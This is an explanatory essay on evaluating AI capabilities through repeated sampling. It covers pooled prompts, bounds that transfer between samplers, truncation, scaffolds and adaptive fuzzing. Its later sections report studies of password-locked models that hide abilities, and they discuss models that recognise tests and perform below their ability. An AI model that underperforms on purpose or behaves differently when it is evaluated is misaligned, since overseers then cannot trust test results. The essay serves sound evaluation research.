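An evaluator who knew that A was better on every problem would use A alone, but splitting attempts between prompts can increase coverage when they suit different problems. If A has p = 0.2 on half of a benchmark and 0 on the rest, and B is the reverse, five attempts per problem with each prompt give expected coverage of 67%, compared with 45% for ten attempts with either one.

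*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) measured the gain from rewording the problems in HumanEval. The best of three rewording methods raised pass@10 above that of repeated sampling from the original wording.

| Model | Relative gain in pass@10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.7% |

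These gains are relative, so if ordinary sampling solved 80% of the problems within ten attempts, a 7% gain would be 5.6 percentage points, or about nine of HumanEval's 164 problems. Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results also exaggerates the gain somewhat.

In another test, translating each problem into Chinese and back before GPT-4o-mini solved it raised pass@10 by 5.7%. One version used four different models as translators. A model that rewrites the problem is part of the sampler, so a success may be partly due to the translator and not only to the model under test.

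If the evaluator draws a new rewording of the prompt at random for every attempt, the attempts are i.i.d. again. The rewording step becomes part of the sampler, and every estimator in the earlier sections applies to this wider sampler. The resulting estimates do not apply to a user who samples repeatedly with one wording.

### What a pooled estimate describes

Prompts can differ in what they let a model do as well as in wording. For reasoning questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five versions of each prompt. One asks for only the letter of the right option, while another lets the model reason first, in up to 256 tokens. Pooling attempts from these two prompts would average the model's ability to answer immediately with its ability to work out an answer.

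The groups-of-k estimator still produces a number when attempts are pooled. In the example above, with five attempts under prompt A and five under prompt B, its pass@5 estimate averages 42%. This is the chance that five attempts picked at random from the ten include a success. Five attempts under A alone would include a success 67% of the time, and five under B never would.

Separate records for each sampler are more useful, because they give an unbiased estimate for any split. If c_A of n_A attempts with A succeeded, and c_B of n_B with B, the estimated chance that k_A attempts with A and k_B with B all fail is

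[C(n_A − c_A, k_A) / C(n_A, k_A)] × [C(n_B − c_B, k_B) / C(n_B, k_B)].

Suppose A succeeded 4 times in 20 and B once in 20. The estimated probability that three attempts with A and two with B all fail is 0.49 × 0.90, or 0.44, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 56%.

Pooling is most misleading when every attempt has failed. Suppose an evaluator makes 190 attempts before a model update and ten after it, and all 200 fail. The 95% upper limit on the average p of those attempts is 1.5%, which is valid even though they came from two versions. But the old version is no longer available, and the evaluator has only ten failures from the new one, which give a 95% upper limit of 26% on its p.

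The same goes for counts of distinct items. Suppose an evaluator collects 500 answers at a low temperature and 500 at a high one, and 100 items appear only once in the pool, 10 from the low temperature and 90 from the high. Good–Turing gives a missing mass of 10%, the chance that the next answer is new if a coin flip decides its temperature. Separate estimates are 10/500, or 2%, for the next low-temperature answer and 90/500, or 18%, for the next high-temperature one. A pooled KnowSum total has the same weakness, since those totals also changed with prompt and temperature.

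### Transferring a limit to another sampler

After 100 failures, an evaluator can say that the tested sampler's p is below 3% with 95% confidence. Saying anything about another sampler requires a limit on how much the two differ. Suppose that no outcome is more than w times as likely under the new sampler as under the tested one. Adding up the probabilities of all the successful outcomes then gives

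new p ≤ w × tested p,

so a limit of 3% becomes 3w%. It is 6% for w = 2 and 30% for w = 10, and once w reaches 34 it is no limit at all. To get back to 3% with w = 10, the evaluator needs about 1,000 failures instead of 100.

Without such a w, there is in general no bound. The new sampler could assign any probability to a successful output that the tested sampler never produces, and no number of failures in the test would reveal it. If an evaluator knew that the probabilities the two samplers assign to any set of outputs differ by at most one percentage point, they could add that point to the limit instead. But such a guarantee is just as hard to obtain, and it is of little use for events much rarer than 1%.

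Evaluations often pick one of several prompts at random for each attempt, which makes w easy to find. With five prompts, every outcome is at least a fifth as likely under the mixture as under any one prompt, so w is 5, and 100 failures limit p for each prompt to 15%. That is close to the 14% limit from the about 20 failures with that prompt alone.

When an evaluator knows how the mix of tasks in use differs from the mix in the test, reweighting the test results estimates the real failure rate more closely than the bound does. Suppose half of a test's tasks are hard, with a 10% failure rate, and half are routine, with a 0.1% failure rate. In use, only 1% of tasks are hard. The test's overall failure rate is 5.05%, and no task is more than 1.98 times as common in use as in the test, so the bound on the real failure rate is 1.98 times 5.05%, or about 10%. Weighting the two groups by their frequencies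 in use gives about 0.2%.

Zhao describes this use of importance sampling as a way to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from tests that seek out failures. Without the correction, a count of faults can be a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites an older study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

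For free text, evaluators can rarely establish w by experiment. If they have the token probabilities of both samplers, they can calculate the ratio for every output they have seen, but w depends on the largest ratio among all possible outputs, including those they haven't seen. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls the idea of testing whether two such distributions are equivalent "arguably vacuous", because the spaces of possible inputs and outputs are so vast. That seems too strong for simple changes to a sampler, because evaluators can get a value of w from the sampler's rules.

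### Truncation, tools and scaffolds

Truncated sampling is one of these simple changes, and its effect depends on the direction of transfer. A typical rule keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, and discards the rest. Suppose every solution requires a token that has a probability of 1% at some step, and attempts that include this token succeed 10% of the time. Without truncation, p is 0.001, and 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If the rule discards the token, p is 0 and no number of attempts will produce a success. A test with truncation therefore gives no bound on p without truncation.

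In the other direction, from an untruncated test to truncated use, the increase in an output's probability is bounded. The rule keeps at least 95% of the probability at each step, so no surviving token becomes more than 1/0.95 times as likely, and an output of L tokens becomes at most (1/0.95)^L times as likely. For 20 tokens, w is 2.8, so a 3% limit from an untruncated test becomes 8.4% for truncated use. For 100 tokens, w is 169, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless. These are worst cases, and the real change in p is usually far smaller.

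Tools and scaffolds can change p by much more. A model that can't run code may have almost no chance of getting a long calculation right, and giving it an interpreter may make success nearly certain.

Suppose a better scaffold raises a model's average score on a benchmark from 60% to 96%. The lower score may be fairer for comparing the model with others tested on the basic scaffold, but the higher score is closer to what users could get. The average rose by a factor of only 1.6, but that factor isn't a value of w, because the average can include a problem on which the model went from almost no chance of success to near certainty.

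To estimate an upper limit on what a determined user could obtain from a model, an evaluator has to test with the best tools and scaffold that such a user could have. If a better scaffold appears after the test, the old failures are weak evidence of what the model can't do with the new one. The old successes are still informative, because anyone who can still use the tested scaffold can obtain them again.

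### Abilities that sampling hardly reaches

A model may have an ability that it almost never shows under ordinary prompts. Evaluators usually can't tell how often this happens, because they don't know which abilities the model has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building such models deliberately. They fine-tuned each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and compared the results with the model's performance with the password to measure how much they had missed.

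They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, which writes very poor code.

On tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise. With enough examples, performance came close to the level reached with the password on every task except explaining faults in code.

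The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B. But they often remained far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many examples they saw. An evaluator looking for an ability that no available person or model can demonstrate would have the same problem.

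Examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, usually even when each branch had its own password. Results on MMLU varied more between subjects. Examples from a field that the researchers had never locked did much less to restore performance in the locked fields, so an evaluator can't expect a few examples of an arbitrary task to bring out everything a model can do.

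When Greenblatt and colleagues had a verifier but no examples, they used reinforcement learning. In one version, they ran 50 rounds, each time training the model on the best 64 of its 640 answers. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining faults. In mathematics it worked poorly for the model that imitated Pythia-1B, because that model almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce. Like RLVR, this training needs some successes to build on, so it is a poor way to find an ability that sampling never reveals.

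These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues note that whether a real model shows an ability may depend on context in far more complex ways than on a password. The lock was also added by fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning can often undo. To check this, they trained tiny models with a lock from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, though the total was still small. The experiments also did not cover cases where developers deliberately protect a hidden ability against fine-tuning.

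Greenblatt and colleagues scored one answer per problem at temperature zero, so their results don't show how many ordinary attempts it would have taken to expose the hidden ability. At a higher temperature, the model might occasionally have given a good answer without the password. The experiments mainly show that an evaluator could see an unfamiliar model fail a hundred times and conclude that it lacks an ability that a few good worked examples would reveal.

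Fine-tuning creates a new sampler, so a success afterwards doesn't always mean the original model had the ability. In the locked models, the researchers knew the ability was there. In other models, the amount of training is a clue. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example suggests the model already could. If the improvement comes after 100,000 examples, the training may have taught the ability. The distinction matters less if users will be able to fine-tune the model, because they could obtain the ability either way.

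### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this danger to Volkswagen concealing its cars' high emissions from regulators. They also cite a milder case in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which shows that a model can perform below its ability in response to a cue nobody planned.

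The effect on an estimate depends on how often the model fails to recognise the test. Suppose a model shows some ability in 20% of attempts in ordinary use and never when it recognises a test, and that it mistakes one test attempt in 20 for ordinary use. Its p in the test is 0.01, so the chance of seeing the ability at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. Here w is 20, because anything the model does in ordinary use is at least a twentieth as likely in the test. If all 100 attempts fail, the 3% limit for the test becomes 60% for ordinary use. If the model always recognises the test, no w exists, so the test results set no limit for ordinary use.

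This calculation assumes that each attempt has its own chance of passing for ordinary use. If the wording of a problem reveals that it is a test, all attempts at that problem share the cue, just as all attempts in a session can share a broken tool. The evaluator would then see the ability on about one problem in 20, and more attempts at the other 19 would not help. It would be better to use those attempts on new problems that look like real requests, such as ones adapted from records of actual use.

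Familiarity with a benchmark can also make a model look more capable than it is. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had detailed knowledge of the standard test datasets on Kaggle, the competition platform where they worked. A model that has seen a problem's solution in training may have a p near 1 on that problem and near 0 on a new one of the same difficulty. Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat test data as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it to a model, and should rely on a steady supply of new tasks. New tasks would reduce both recognition and memorisation, but they acknowledge that this approach makes results harder to reproduce.

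### When the search learns

The distribution can also change because the search learns from what it finds. Software testing offers the best measurements of the resulting error. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software to try to make it fail. *STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, applied unseen-species methods to fuzzing by treating the paths a program can take as species. Good–Turing then estimates the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reaches something new. A new fault can only turn up when something new happens, so the discovery probability is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a new fault.

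A simple fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution, as the formula requires. The popular greybox fuzzers instead save each input that reaches new code and make later inputs by altering the saved ones. The chance of reaching a particular fault therefore changes during the search, which researchers call adaptive bias.

Suppose an input must pass two checks to expose a fault. A random input passes the first with probability 1 in 100,000 and then the second with probability 1 in 1,000, so it exposes the fault with probability 1 in 100 million. After 100,000 failures, the 95% upper limit on that probability is 0.003%. Then an input passes the first check and the fuzzer saves it. If half of all later inputs are altered copies of that input that still pass the first check, the chance of exposing the fault rises to 0.05% per input, which is 50,000 times the original chance and 17 times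 the limit.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for simple fuzzers systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer is adaptive. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls below the acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed new estimators to correct the underestimation.

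Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, later tested two of these corrections on eight widely used programs. They ran 20 day-long searches per program, then continued each for a second day to measure the true discovery probability. One correction, the Reset estimator, counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last saved an input. Its estimates were too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program, and by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The other correction, which averages separate estimates for each saved input, was too high by a factor of about 70.

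The Reset estimator's error doesn't measure how far off plain Good–Turing would be, because Reset divides a recent count by the number of inputs in the whole search. Its estimate therefore drops to almost nothing whenever the fuzzer has just saved an input. The second correction overestimates the risk, partly because it gives a large default value to saved inputs that the fuzzer has hardly used. Overestimating is the safer error, but an engineer who followed this estimate would keep testing long after the real risk had become acceptable.

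Lee and Böhme improved the second correction by counting the inputs that reach new code instead of the pieces of new code they reach, since one input can reach hundreds of pieces. Their estimates were still too high by a factor of about 33 on average. The same method was far more accurate when they switched off the fuzzer's learning, as the average errors for four of the programs show.

| Program | Average error without learning | Average error with learning |
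|---|---|---|
| SQLite (database) | 14% | 135% |
| FreeType (fonts) | 20% | about 1,050% |
| Libxml2 (document files) | 11% | about 1,660% |
| Libjpeg (images) | 46% | about 24,600% |

The same bias can make forecasts of progress too high or too low. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, cut a search into shorter stretches, during which the distribution changes less, and shuffle the order of the inputs within each stretch. They estimate the discovery rate from each shuffled stretch, plot the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of time, and extend the line. In week-long searches on five programs, this reduced the forecast error at least tenfold on four of them, compared with a standard method from ecology that ignores adaptive bias. It did particularly well on long forecasts, up to three times the length of the search so far.

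An AI agent that saves promising partial solutions and builds on them searches much like a greybox fuzzer. The fuzzing results can't show how large the error would be for such an agent, because a language model's guesses are far better directed than random changes to a file. But the risk is still that the evaluator underestimates the chance of success, since a long run of failures may end just after the agent has saved the step that makes success likely. An evaluator can avoid this bias by restarting the whole search several times and counting each search as one attempt. The estimate then applies only to searches of that length, and one search ten times longer may find things that ten short ones would not.
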